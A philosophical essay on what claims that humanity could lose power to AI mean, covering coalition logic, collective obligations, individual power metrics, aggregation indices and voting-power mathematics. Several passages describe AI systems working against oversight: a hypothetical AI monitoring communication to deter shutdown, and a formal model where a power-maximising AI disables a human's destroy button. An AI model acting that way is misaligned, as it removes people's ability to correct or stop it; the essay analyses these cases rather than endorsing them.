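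Coalition logic gives the same result for a slightly different reason. If two people have a strategy that works whatever everyone else does, it still works if Carol joins them, whatever she does. As Pauly notes, a group that grows may gain power but doesn't lose any. But it may not gain any. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasoning About Power in Games* (2017) describes how the six founding members of the European Economic Community voted. A proposal from the Commission, the Community's executive, needed 12 votes. France, Germany and Italy had four each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. The other countries all had an even number of votes, so no coalition of them could be exactly one vote short of 12, and Luxembourg's vote could never make a difference. Proposals from elsewhere also needed the support of four countries, so Luxembourg's vote could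 make a difference to those.

Because a group inherits the abilities of its parts, humanity can shut down a dangerous system if a dozen engineers can, even if everyone else has never heard of it. Humanity's joint power is therefore at least as great as that of its most powerful part, even when that part is a single ruler. So the joint-ability reading measures what people can still achieve together, but not who among them has a say in it.

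### Abilities that nobody can organise

A defender of the second premise could grant all of this and object that an ability nobody can organise isn't worth calling power. Perhaps the soldiers of the German army in 1940, for example, could have stopped Hitler if each had tried in the right way. But they had good reason to distrust each other, and so no effective way to coordinate. According to Wringe, Holly Lawford-Smith concludes that they could not have launched a coup. Wringe replies that they could have stopped Hitler in the plural sense in which the people around the rock can lift it.

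Collins says humanity is able to have everyone who can touch their nose do so at four o'clock next Tuesday. This sounds absurd only because people have no reason to do it. If aliens sent everyone a message threatening to destroy the planet otherwise, nobody would question the ability. She thinks counting such cases as abilities is politically important because it "prevents us from claiming inability when we simply lack will". For example, a government that says nothing can be done about climate change often means that it doesn't want to pay for action.

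This is a good reply to people who make excuses, but the soldiers lacked a safe way to find out who else would act and when to move. Each of them might already have had the will to get rid of Hitler and been ready to act if enough others were. The aliens' message gives everyone instructions on what to do and when, as well as a motive, so the example can't show that only a motive was missing.

Organising a group is itself a collective action. *The Feasibility of Collectives' Actions* (Lawford-Smith 2012) describes four strangers in a stairwell who find a child trapped under a piano. They could lift the piano if they formed a group, but none of them can form a group alone. Each would first have to get the others to join, which again depends on what the others will do, and so on. The regress stops only when someone believes that the others will do their share. A shout may be enough to create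 that belief in a stairwell, but among billions of people whose governments distrust each other, it may take decades of negotiation or never form.

People can also be unable to do something, in an ordinary sense, because nobody knows how. For example, ten people might each control one dial of a safe. Each can turn her dial to any number, and one combination always opens the safe. On Collins's analysis, these people seem able to open it even if nobody knows the combination. Coalition logic gives the same result, because it requires only that a winning joint strategy exist. In the same sense, humanity might be able to stop a dangerous AI system by a method nobody will ever discover.

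Collins allows abilities to come in degrees. She says the East German people were more able to bring down the Berlin Wall in 1989 than in 1969 if, across various scenarios, their actions would have secured its fall more reliably in 1989. One plausible difference is that Soviet troops were much less likely to intervene in 1989. But she compares only scenarios in which people exercise their individual abilities. So on her account, if East Germans in 1989 had merely been more ready to protest, or better at finding one another, the Wall would have been more likely to fall, but they would not have been more able to bring it down.

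The same limitation applies to AI. Suppose that AI systems monitor all communication and report anyone who proposes shutting them down, so nobody dares to mention it. If everyone walked to the power stations on the same morning, they would still succeed in shutting the systems down. By Collins's analysis and by Pauly's, people have therefore lost no joint ability, though most of them would say they had lost power. A defender of the joint-ability reading has to choose between what people could do if they somehow acted together and what they could organise in their actual circumstances. The second is closer to what most warnings are about.

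This choice doesn't save the second premise. People can sometimes act together without becoming one agent, whether or not they are organised. Wringe describes passengers on a sinking boat near land, some of whom can't swim. If those who can swim jump out, the crew can bring the rest ashore. There is no time to agree on a decision procedure, but each swimmer can see what to do. If someone locked the swimmers in their cabins, they would lose the power to save the boat, although together they had never been one agent. The objection is more damaging to the claim that humanity has much joint power worth having. For a problem like AI, where people disagree about what to do and few can see what their own part would be, this power may be quite small.

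### Control over AI and control over what people care about

The shutdown example concerns power over an AI system, which Chin and colleagues argue is often the wrong thing to focus on. Most discussions of loss of control are about whether people can constrain what AI systems do. But people also want a reliable supply of food, friendships, and products that work, and perfect control over an AI system doesn't guarantee any of these. People could also have what they want without directly controlling every AI system.

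Chin and colleagues therefore define control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not foregone conclusions, and to achieve them reliably. They add that control always belongs to a particular person or group and concerns goals at a particular level. A company's managers might lose control of their software but still control the company, and one group may control a situation that another does not.

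Their distinction fits well with coalition logic if one describes outcomes in enough detail. Suppose the three people in the example keep their button and the AI system has no veto, but the system now runs the town's water supply and nobody remembers how to run it by hand. They can still shut the system down, and they can still keep the water running, but they can no longer do both. They have lost power without anyone taking it from them, and someone who checked only whether the button worked would not notice.

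The definition of control requires more organisation than Collins's analysis does. Someone in control must be able to set goals as well as achieve them, and Chin and colleagues count a group that can't "come together" to choose goals as one that has lost control, or never had it. The soldiers of 1940 might have had the joint ability to stop Hitler, but they did not have control in this sense. Humanity, too, could have a great deal of joint ability and little control. Someone who warns that humanity will lose control of its future may mean that people will no longer be able to achieve certain things together, or that they will no longer be able to choose which things to achieve. It is hard for humanity to lose the ability to choose its goals if it never had it, so the no-subject argument is stronger against warnings about control than against warnings about power.

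### Whether humanity must keep control

Collins denies that humanity can have duties. She argues that only something that can make decisions can have an obligation, and that non-agentive groups can't make decisions. Her argument bears on the common claim that humanity must keep control of AI, which seems to assign humanity a duty.

Collins defends the claim about decisions by considering ways in which such a group might seem to decide. Every human being might separately decide to help halt climate change. But each of these billions of decisions is under the control of the person who makes it, and saying that humanity decided adds nothing to the explanation. People might instead persuade each other in an online forum, but each still has the final say over what she will do. Or they might make conditional commitments, as when one person says she will go for a walk if her friend will, and he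 says that in that case he will too. Their statements together cause both of them to walk, but Collins doesn't think they have made a group decision. A driver who will turn left if the car in front does has not made a joint decision with the driver ahead. The friends, unlike the drivers, speak to each other openly, but they are still two people who communicate and then each decide.

Collins argues that obligations are supposed to guide action, and that they do so through decisions. This is why we make demands on adults, companies and states, but not on infants or volcanoes. An adult who is excused for breaking a promise may still owe an apology, whereas an infant had no obligation in the first place. Collins then imagines God or aliens announcing through a loudspeaker that humanity must halt climate change. Anyone who heard this would feel that it demanded far more than she could do. For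 this reason, Collins also denies that all people hold the obligation jointly, at least in such large cases, but finds joint obligations more plausible for two people.

Wringe, who thinks that humanity can have obligations, replies that one can address a demand to several people at once without addressing a single agent, just as a speaker can use "you" in the plural. The swimmers on the sinking boat could not excuse themselves afterwards by saying that they had not been an agent. An attractive explanation is that they together had an obligation to save the others, which gave each of them an obligation to jump. In this paper Wringe aims to show that the principle that "ought" implies "can" doesn't rule out obligations of humanity, and he doesn't claim that the boat proves that humanity has them.

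The case counts against the idea that only agents can have obligations, but it doesn't fully answer Collins's point about guidance. Each swimmer who hears "save the boat" knows to jump, but someone who hears "keep control of AI" may have no idea whether to change jobs, write to a politician, or do nothing. Wringe rejects the view that a group is obliged to do only what its members believe they can do, because people could then reduce their obligations by spreading pessimism. His argument also raises some difficulty for Collins. If a duty lapses when nobody can see their part in it, persuading the public that nothing can be done about AI would release everyone from the duty. Collins could answer that it would release nobody, because the obligations that matter belong to individuals, companies and states. In the later *What Can We Do?* (2025), Wringe argues that people can fittingly feel a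 collective regret about a harm that no existing agent could have prevented, if they could have formed an agent able to prevent it.

If Collins is right, humanity has no duty to keep control. "Humanity must keep control" can still mean that it would be terrible for people to lose what they can do together, or that particular agents have duties to prevent this loss. A government can have a duty to negotiate a treaty, and a company can have a duty not to build a system it can't shut down. Humanity can also lose a power it had no duty to keep, just as a person can lose her sight without violating any duty.

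## Adding up the power of individual people

On the aggregative reading, a claim about humanity's power is about the power of many individual people, just as the finding that a country's people have grown taller is about their individual heights. Someone who adopts this reading therefore doesn't have to take a side in the dispute about what groups can do or owe.

Adding up individual power requires a measure of one person's power and a rule for combining billions of these measurements into one figure. Both depend on judgments about which abilities matter and whose losses matter most. People who judge differently can therefore disagree about whether humanity has lost power, even if they agree about what happened to each person.

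### How much power one person has

In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure called empowerment. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) describes it as the channel capacity between a person's actions and the resulting states of the environment, which is the most information those actions can pass on to the outcome. Suppose a dial has eight settings and each reliably produces a different room temperature. Whoever controls the dial has three bits of empowerment, because it takes three yes-or-no choices to pick one of eight temperatures. If the dial isn't connected to the heating, that person has no empowerment.

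Heitzig and Potham object that this measure leaves out goals and ignores the mistakes people make. They think of power as the ability to attain a wide range of goals, and have developed a measure of that ability in two papers. The later one, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), starts from a person's chances of getting each of the things she might want.

A goal in their model is a set of states of the world, namely those in which the person would have what she wants. Her capability for a goal *g*, written C(*g*), is 1 if the world is already in one of those states. Otherwise it is the capability she can expect to have one step later, multiplied by a discount factor below 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, someone who is certain to reach a goal in three steps has a capability of 0.9³, or about 0.73. The expectation depends on how she would act if she had that goal,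 and on how other people and the AI system would act. Her power in bits is then

I = log₂ Σ C(*g*)^ζ

where the sum runs over all her possible goals, and ζ (zeta) is a number greater than 1, for which Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. If we ignore discounting, someone who can bring about any one of eight outcomes for certain has log₂ 8, or three bits, as with the dial.

The exponent ζ gives more weight to reliable outcomes. One person might have a choice between two certain outcomes, and another a choice between two coin tosses, which together offer four different goals, each with a chance of one half. Without the exponent, both choices would count the same, since four halves make two. With ζ = 2, the certain outcomes give one bit and the coin tosses give none. The logarithm is used so that the bits from unrelated choices add up. Someone who can pick any of eight jobs and any of four towns has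 32 combinations, which give five bits, three from the jobs and two from the towns.

The formula covers the goals a person might have, regardless of which ones she actually has. Heitzig and Potham argue that people's goals change and that nobody can reliably infer them. Ignoring actual goals also fits the ordinary idea of power, since a prisoner who has come to want nothing beyond his cell has very little power even though he gets everything he wants.

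The measure also accounts for human error. Suppose a woman faces several buttons that do different things, and is ten times as likely to press the one she wants as any other particular button. With ζ = 2, she has 0.7 bits of power with two buttons, and her power peaks at 1.5 bits with nine. With a hundred buttons, she presses the right one less than a tenth of the time and has less power than with two. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* gives a more extreme example, a remote control for the whole universe. A person who receives it from an AI system isn't particularly empowered if nobody tells her what the buttons do.

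Deciding which goals to include is harder. Every goal counts equally, so a person who can choose among 1,024 ringtones has ten bits of power, while a person who can choose only whether to eat today has one. Heitzig and Potham would derive the list of goals from what large language models have learned about the goals people generally have. They also warn that a convenient choice of goals could lead to wishful thinking. Bales's notion of incapacitation avoids counting ringtones because it concerns the capacities needed for a flourishing life, but someone must then decide what a flourishing life requires.

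### Ten people and four indices

Suppose ten people have 10 units of power each, where a unit is one option that a person can reliably choose. In case A, one of them gains from AI and rises to 200 units, while the other nine fall to 2 each. In case B, all ten fall to 2 each.

| Index | At the start | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 100 | 218 | 20 |
| Median | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum of base-2 logarithms | 33.2 | 16.6 | 10 |
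| Sum of −1/x | −1 | −4.5 | −5 |

Humanity's power, measured as the sum of individuals' power, more than doubles in case A. The sum counts each unit of power equally, no matter who has it, so one person's gain of 190 outweighs the nine others' combined loss of 72. A single dictator with enough options could offset the losses of any number of people who had lost everything.

Using the median reflects a concern for the typical person. The median is the same in both cases because the winner's gain doesn't affect it, but it can also stay the same when the people at the bottom lose power. If four of the ten lost all their power and the other six kept their 10 units, the median would still be 10.

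The sum of logarithms is the total of everyone's bits. It treats any doubling of a person's power as equally good, whether from 2 units to 4 or from 2,000 to 4,000. Each extra unit therefore counts for less as a person becomes more powerful, but the total contribution from one person's gains has no limit. If the winner in case A reached about 19.5 million units, the index would return to 33.2 and show no loss, even though nine people out of ten had lost four fifths of their power.

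With −1/x, someone who starts with 10 units can add at most 0.1 to the index, however much power she gains, whereas a fall from 10 units to 2 lowers it by 0.4. The winner's gain can't make up for the loss of even one of the other nine, so case A scores close to case B. The drawback is that the index gives little credit for widespread progress. If nine people doubled their power to 20 units and the tenth fell to 1, the index would drop from −1 to −1.45, and humanity would count as having lost power.

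Anyone who says that humanity gained or lost power in case A is therefore taking a view on how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. I think the sum is the hardest of the four to defend as an account of what the warnings mean, because people who warn about disempowerment would hardly be reassured if one person's enormous gain outweighed other people's losses.

### Giving most weight to the least powerful

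Heitzig and Potham combine individual power with the formula

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where the sum now runs over people, and ξ (xi) is a positive number that sets how strongly the formula favours those with little power. If ξ is 1, the term for each person is 1 divided by her effective number of options. The formula then ranks outcomes exactly as the sum of −1/x does, and the outer logarithm only converts the result into bits. In the example, P goes from 0 to −2.2 in case A and −2.3 in case B.

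In 2026 Heitzig and Potham derived this formula from axioms, as welfare economists do for measures of income or wellbeing. Some of the axioms are familiar. Only the power of individuals matters, and swapping two people's levels of power makes no difference. Anyone's gain increases the total if nobody else loses, which isn't true of the median. People who have the same power in two situations don't affect which one ranks higher.

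Another axiom is the Pigou–Dalton principle, which comes from the study of economic inequality. It holds that a transfer from a richer person to a poorer one is an improvement if it doesn't reverse their positions. Heitzig and Potham adopt it because they don't want AI systems to concentrate power in a few hands. They apply it to bits, which is more demanding than applying it to options. Someone with 64 options has six bits, and someone with 4 options has two. If one bit moves from the first person to the second, they end up with 32 and 8 options. P rises even though their combined total falls from 68 options to 40. The sum of logarithms fails this axiom because moving a bit from one person to another leaves it unchanged.

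Heitzig and Potham also require a "disempowerment focus", meaning that adding a person with unlimited power must not change P. Their main worry is human disempowerment, so they want the weight of the most powerful people to shrink to nothing as their power grows. This excludes the sum and the sum of logarithms, which a single all-powerful person would make infinite. Another axiom limits trade-offs by requiring that some losses to one person be too severe for any gain to another, equally powerful person to make up for. They add a technical condition that discounting everyone's capabilities by the same factor must not change the ranking, and another condition that fixes the scale. Given the other axioms, either the Pigou–Dalton principle or the limit on trade-offs is enough to yield the formula.

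The 2025 paper gives a more direct reason for setting ξ to 1. Taking away someone's last choice between two options then lowers P by more than any gain to one other person can raise it, if that other person already has at least one bit. Heitzig and Potham relate this to the idea that individuals have minimal rights. But the protection is weak in a large population, because two people who each start with one bit and gain enough can together outweigh the loss. In general, the formula protects a person's last bit against the gains of up to 2^ξ − 1 such people, or three if ξ is 2 and seven if ξ is 3. To protect it against the gains of eight billion others, ξ would have to be about 33. P would then depend almost entirely on the least powerful people alive, such as newborn babies, who can do almost nothing, and it would hardly change whatever happened to adults.

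The formula also behaves oddly when the number of people changes. Everyone with finite power adds to the sum inside the logarithm, so every birth lowers P. If the formula stops counting people when they die, every death raises P. In case B, the death of five of the ten people would move the sum of −1/x from −5 to −2.5, which looks like an improvement. Heitzig and Potham suggest that one can read P as the negative of aggregate disempowerment, and they expect problems of population ethics when the measure covers very many people. Some warnings about AI concern events that kill large numbers of people, so anyone using the formula to assess those warnings would have to keep counting the dead as people who had lost their power.

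### What the measure would lead an AI system to do

Heitzig and Potham intend their measure as an objective for AI systems, which would choose actions that tend to keep human power high in the long run. They also combine P across time and across uncertain outcomes, penalising risk and variation in power over time. The system would maximise the result only "softly", favouring higher-scoring actions without always taking the highest-scoring one, because the measure might miss something important about power.

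A 2025 experiment tested the idea in a gridworld, a small simulated floor plan divided into squares. A robot shared it with one simulated human, and a locked door blocked her way to the square she wanted to reach. The robot didn't know which square she wanted and learned only to increase her power to reach squares in general. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of her way. This is a sensible result, but with only one person to help, the experiment provides no evidence about the rule for combining different people's power.

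The 2026 paper proves results about simple models, again mostly with one human, rather than running simulations. Some of these results are less comforting. In one model, the human can press a button that pauses the AI system and another that destroys it, and the system can disable either. For most settings of the model, the system leaves the pause button working and disables the destroy button. Destroying the system would permanently deprive her of its help, and she would lose more power that way than the button gives her. By this measure, people's power could rise while they lost the ability to get rid of an AI system, which many would consider the power most worth keeping. This is because the measure treats all goals alike, so enough ordinary options can outweigh a vital one.

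### When one person's power is command over another

One might object that adding up people's power makes no sense, because much of it is power over each other. A manager's power includes deciding when a cashier works, so adding his power to hers seems to count her work twice. If all power were like this, whatever one person gained, someone else would lose, and we would learn nothing from the total.

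The best reply is to add up only power-to, and to count power-over through its effects on what each person can bring about. Suppose the cashier has four ways to spend her Sunday and the manager has ten ways to spend his. If he gains the authority to decide how she spends hers, she has one option left and he can choose any of 40 combinations. The choice among her four options is now his, so it is still counted only once. Measured in bits, she has lost two and he has gained two.

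The example shows why bits are a better unit than options for adding up power. Counted in options, the pair's total rises from 14 to 41, so her subjection registers as an improvement. Counted in bits, the total stays the same, and the change is worse under the Pigou–Dalton principle because bits moved from the weaker person to the stronger one. The sum of −1/x, where x is each person's number of options, also falls, from −0.35 to about −1.03. Heitzig and Potham remark that if people spend money on getting others to make independent choices in their favour, their power in bits could plausibly grow in proportion to their money.

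This reply doesn't cover every case. If the manager could order the cashier to work on Sundays but almost never would, her chance of a free Sunday would barely change. A measure based on how people are expected to act would record only a small loss, although she is still subject to his power. If that power is illegitimate, she is dominated in Bales's sense. Heitzig and Potham average over the goals other people might have, which partly captures this, but they concede that they didn't investigate how people influence one another's power.

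Adding up individual power can also overstate what people can do together. If two sisters share a car that neither uses much, each can usually drive wherever she likes. They can't drive to different towns at the same time, but the total includes both trips. In a footnote, Heitzig and Potham mention the alternative of measuring every group's power to attain collective goals and basing the overall figure on all these groups. This might solve the car problem, but it would abandon the idea that humanity's power depends only on the power of individuals.

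### Measuring disempowerment in conversations

Applying Heitzig and Potham's measure to real people would require a model of what everyone could bring about and how everyone else would respond. Researchers have so far measured much narrower things. *Who's in Charge?*, a January 2026 paper by researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere, analysed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude in one week of December 2025. It defined situational disempowerment as having inaccurate beliefs about reality, making value judgments that aren't authentically one's own, or acting against one's values.

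A small Claude model first removed conversations that were plainly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. A larger one then rated the rest on a scale from none to severe. When researchers compared the larger model's ratings with human ones, over 95 per cent were within one level. Researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what a person values or does afterwards, so the ratings mostly concern the potential for disempowerment. For example, a chatbot might confirm a user's belief that relatives and government agents are conspiring against him, or write all of a user's romantic messages for her to send word for word.

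Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common of the three kinds, appearing in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users showed signs of having actually come to hold distorted beliefs. In 0.018 per cent, there were signs that users had acted in ways that didn't reflect their values, and they often regretted it. The study found no cases of actual distortion of value judgments, though users might not have noticed it or returned to mention it. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software development, which made up roughly 40 per cent of all conversations.

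These rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential for distorted beliefs. The researchers also looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025 and found that moderate or severe potential became more common over the year. They couldn't determine why. People may have become more willing to discuss personal problems with a chatbot, or different people may have started giving ratings.

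The study doesn't measure humanity's power. It counts conversations, so it can't show whether a few people had many worrying ones or many people had one each. It doesn't compare what these people believed or did with what they would have believed or done without a chatbot, when they might have asked a friend or a fortune-teller. It also doesn't subtract these harms from the power people gained in other conversations, for instance by learning how to appeal against an eviction.

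Situational disempowerment concerns outcomes, not capacities. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to write her comment on a plan to clear a forest, and the comment misrepresents her view. By the definition in *Who's in Charge?*, she is disempowered to some extent, though she could have written the comment herself and still can next time. If disempowerment means losing power one had, she has lost very little. The paper also allows that a prisoner can be situationally empowered if he understands his circumstances and acts on his own values. Rates of situational disempowerment could therefore fall to zero in a world where people saw clearly that they could no longer change anything.

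### Indicators for whole societies

Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators closer to the scale of their warning. For the economy, they would track AI's share of national income separately from the shares of labour and capital, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how much those systems spend without supervision. For culture, they suggest measuring how much widely consumed content is made by people, and how common and deep people's relationships with AI systems become. Their political indicators include the role of AI in courts and security forces, how well traditional democratic mechanisms work, and the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand it. They would also watch for losses that spread from one area to another, for example through AI involvement in lobbying.

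Most of these figures would measure how much AI systems do, not how much power people have lost. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* makes this criticism of many such proposals. If everyone uses AI to write all their code, they may have lost control of their software, or they may be able to build more of what they want. Kulveit and colleagues list how to distinguish helpful augmentation from harmful displacement as an open research question.

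The indicators also don't show who loses. If one engineer's salary rose by as much as nine colleagues lost in total, labour's share of income wouldn't change. The plain sum in the ten-person example has the same weakness, which would remain even if everyone agreed on how to tell helpful uses of AI from harmful ones.

*A few quick thoughts* suggests adding evidence about the people involved, by interviewing them or testing whether they can predict what a system will do. An artist who can realise a particular vision has more power over her work than someone who types prompts and picks the best result. Researchers could also check whether officials who approve an AI system's decisions are rubber-stamping them, by slipping in decisions that the officials ought to flag. If they pass nearly all of these, their right of veto gives them little power. This seems to me the most promising of the suggestions,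 because it tests what people can do when it matters. But one reader replied that such tests will tend to find the failures their designers expect. They could miss an official who spots the error but keeps quiet for fear of liability.

Asking people whether they feel disempowered is easier but less reliable. In *Who's in Charge?*, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, and to conversations in which they had apparently adopted false beliefs.

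### A single score for human agency

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026) combines everything into one score for human agency, between 0 and 1. It doesn't calculate the score for any real or imagined society. It acknowledges that the scale doesn't specify how influence is distributed among people or which decisions they can still contest, and says that an actual assessment would have to specify both.

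To score the ten-person example on each index, one can find the equal amount of power per person that would give the same result and divide it by the original 10 units. Case B scores 0.2 on every index, because everyone has 2 units. Case A scores 0.2 by the median, 0.22 by the sum of −1/x and 0.32 by the sum of logarithms. By the plain sum it scores 2.18, which the scale would have to cap at 1. Depending on the index, Case A could therefore leave human agency at full strength or reduce it by four fifths.

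However, it isn't clear that any of these indices would capture what the paper means by agency, which is people's practical ability, through appropriate institutions, to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and change the arrangements that govern AI. A single voter has hardly any of this ability alone, so an average of individual influence would be close to 0 even in a well-run democracy. An index that gave such a democracy a high score would have to measure something its citizens have together.

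## How individual and collective power can move in opposite directions

What a group can do depends on how many options each member has and on how those options combine. A change that gives every member more options can therefore reduce what the group can do.

### Power over each other and power together

The sociologist Talcott Parsons objected to the idea that a society contains a fixed amount of power for people to fight over. As the reference entry *collective and distributive power* explains, his 1960 essay distinguished distributive power, which one party has over another, from collective power, which people gain when cooperation increases their joint power over a third party. In 1963 he compared power to money, arguing that leaders whom people trust can increase a society's power much as banks can increase the money supply by lending.

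Michael Mann adopted the distinction in *The Sources of Social Power* (1986) and included nature among the things people can jointly gain power over. *Is Power Zero-sum or Variable-sum?* (Read, 2011) describes Machiavelli's view that the Senate and people of Rome could both gain power, but only by conquering someone else. Humanity as a whole has nobody else to conquer, but it can still gain power over nature, for example by draining marshes and curing diseases.

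Mann also thought that the two kinds of power tend to grow together, because large common projects need supervisors, who are well placed to take advantage of everyone else. But they need not grow at the same time. Domhoff argues in *An Invitation to a Four-Network Theory of Power* (2012) that collective power came first in human history and distributive power much later. If so, people hunted and gathered together for a very long time before a few could rule the rest.

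*"Power" in the Recent Writings of Talcott Parsons* (*Sociology*, 1968) argues that Parsons's account is at least as partisan as the one he wanted to replace, because he sets most of the disputed issues aside as unimportant. The criticism is fair if one uses collective power to judge how well a society treats its members. Forced labourers who build a canal add to what their society can do, but they may have no say in who gets the water.

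Hannah Arendt went further than Parsons and denied that individuals have power at all. In *On Violence* (1969), she defines power as the human ability to act in concert and holds that it always belongs to a group. A president is "in power" because many people have empowered him to act in their name. A person alone has strength, and a gunman has violence, which relies on weapons, whereas power relies on numbers of people. On her definitions, a group's power cannot be the sum of its members' individual power, because individuals have none.

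Much of this is a choice of words, since one can translate Arendt's "strength" as the power-to of an individual. But she also claims that even the most violent rulers depend on support. Slave owners, whom their slaves always outnumbered, relied on organised solidarity among themselves. In the Hungarian revolution, weapons changed hands within hours once soldiers would no longer obey. Arendt thinks only the development of robot soldiers could change this, since it might allow one man to destroy whomever he pleased at the push of a button. A ruler with such soldiers would deprive people of a power they had only together. Each human soldier would lose little individual power, because no soldier could have stopped the ruler by refusing an order alone.

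Arendt is less clear about whether people have power that they aren't using. In her earlier book *The Human Condition*, she writes that power arises when people act together and "vanishes the moment they disperse", a line discussed in *Power, Arrest, Dispersal* (Markell, 2011). Taken strictly, this would leave humanity with little power to lose, because it so rarely acts together. In *On Violence*, however, she describes a few students who shout down a lecture that most of the audience wanted to hear, and says that the majority refuses to use its power, which implies that it has power even when it doesn't act. This is much closer to the joint-ability reading, and it fits warnings about AI better, since people can lose a power they have never needed to use.

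### The locked room

In *The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom* (1983), the philosopher G. A. Cohen uses an example to show how little we can infer about a group's freedom from what each member can do. Ten people are in a room with one locked door and one heavy key. Any of them can, with effort, pick up the key, open the door and leave. But the jailer has rigged the door to close for good after one person gets out. Nobody tries to leave. Cohen says that each of the ten is free to leave, because nothing stands in her way, but that they suffer from collective unfreedom, because they can't all leave.

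The room is a model of the labour market. A worker under capitalism can sometimes stop working for others, for example by opening a shop. If there are more such opportunities than workers trying to take them, each worker is free to leave her class, even though there are far too few for the whole class to leave. George Brenkert objected that the individual worker isn't free in this way. Cohen (1985) defended his original argument in a reply, *Are workers forced to sell their labor power?*

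This is a good answer as long as few people try, but each person's freedom then depends on what the others want. Someone who thinks free people must not be at the mercy of others can say each prisoner was unfree all along, since any of the other nine could have taken the exit first. On that view, the individuals are as unfree as the group.

A similar result holds for power. *Essays in Power, Freedom, and Success* defines power as the ability to force an outcome, and freedom as not being prevented from doing or having something. Each person in the room is free to leave but can't force her own exit, because someone else might reach the key first. Together, the ten can ensure that any one of them gets out if the others stand aside, but they can't get two people out.

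The example still shows that one kind of fact about individuals doesn't settle what the group can do. Ten people could leave a second room that is identical except that its door stays open once someone unlocks it, while only one can leave the first. Yet if nobody in either room wants to leave, everyone in both can truthfully say that she could leave if she tried. The rooms differ in what each person could do if the others acted differently. A complete set of such facts would settle what the group can do, but simply adding up what each person can do leaves out how people's options depend on each other.

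If AI took over most paid work, any one worker might still be able to retrain for one of the remaining jobs, but there might be too few of those jobs for every worker to do so. The common reassurance that workers can retrain doesn't account for this.

### The power to block and the power to act

In Cohen's room, the group has less power than the individuals' freedom suggests. Voting rules can go further and increase one kind of individual power while reducing the group's. Coleman (1968) analyses this mathematically in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*. The paper, which appeared in a book in 1971, is well known, but Leech (2002) argues in *The use of Coleman's power indices to inform the choice of voting* that most later writers overlooked its distinctive feature, which is that it measures the group's power as well as its members'.

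Suppose five people vote yes or no on a proposal, which gives 32 possible combinations of votes. The group's power to act is the share of combinations in which the proposal passes. Under majority rule it passes in 16 of the 32, because ten combinations have exactly three yes votes, five have four, and one has five. A member's power to prevent action is the share of passing combinations that would fail if she switched her vote from yes to no. Her switch changes the result only if exactly two of the other four vote yes, which can happen in six ways, so her power to prevent action is 6/16. Her power to initiate action is the share of failing combinations that would pass if she switched from no to yes, which is also 6/16 under majority rule.

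| Yes votes needed | Group's power to act | Each member's power to prevent action | Each member's power to initiate action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 31/32 | 0.032 | 1 |
| 3 of 5 (majority) | 16/32 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 4 of 5 (four fifths) | 6/32 | 0.667 | 0.154 |
| 5 of 5 (unanimity) | 1/32 | 1 | 0.032 |

When the group moves from majority rule to unanimity, every member gains a complete veto, and the group loses most of its power to act. Each member also loses nearly all her power to initiate action. If everyone else votes at random, the chance that her vote decides the outcome falls from 6/16 to 1/16. Individual blocking power therefore rises as collective power falls, but giving everyone a veto doesn't make individuals stronger overall.

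John Maynard Keynes made the same point in 1943, when Britain and the United States were negotiating over what became the International Monetary Fund. The Americans, who had a third of the votes, wanted major decisions to require a four-fifths majority so that they could block anything they disliked. Keynes replied that the rule would limit their power to make changes as much as it increased their power to prevent them. The Americans insisted, and a special majority for important decisions became a lasting feature of the Fund. Leech calculates that under the 85 per cent threshold later applied to these decisions, the five largest members have close to zero power by every measure, except that the United States can block any such decision.

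The United Nations Security Council is another case. Coleman concluded that its rules almost immobilised it from the start, and that its enlargement in 1965, which gave four more states a seat and a vote, further reduced its ability to act. Originally a resolution needed seven of eleven votes, including those of all five permanent members. If abstentions count as votes against, 57 of the 2,048 possible combinations of votes met this requirement, or about 2.8 per cent. After the enlargement, a resolution needed nine of fifteen votes, still including all five permanent members, and the share fell to about 2.6 per cent.

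These calculations treat all combinations of votes as equally likely, though real members often agree. Leech explains that this assumption reflects members' right to vote either way, so the calculations measure the power that the rules alone give them rather than predict how they will vote. In practice, a council whose members usually agree may act often under a rule that would keep a divided council from acting.

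The measure also reflects how many members have to agree, which coalition logic leaves out if one looks only at the whole group. Five people who all vote yes can pass a proposal under any of the rules in the table, so together they can force the same outcomes under every rule. If humanity could act only with the consent of twenty governments, it could still do anything that all twenty could agree on, but only about one in a million combinations of their votes would lead to action.

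### One vote among a million

Individual power can also shrink while collective power stays the same, as when an electorate grows. *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power* (Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx, 2002) defines voting power as the probability that a single vote is decisive, and notes that calculations usually assume that everyone votes by tossing a coin. On that assumption, with 101 voters and two options, a vote is decisive only if the other 100 split evenly, which happens with a probability of about 0.08. With 1,000,001 voters, the probability is about 0.0008. Each voter in the larger electorate has 99 per cent less voting power, but both electorates are certain to choose one of the two options.

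The assumption that people vote like tossed coins makes close elections seem too common. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, a study of American and European elections by Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, found that the chance of a decisive vote falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of voters, not to its square root, as coin tossing implies. If an electorate became ten thousand times larger, each voter would then have about a ten-thousandth of the power she had before, rather than a hundredth. The same pattern appears if support for a proposal is equally likely to be anywhere between 45 and 55 per cent. Among a million other voters, that range covers about 100,000 possible totals, only one of which is an exact tie, and the number of possible totals grows in proportion to the electorate.

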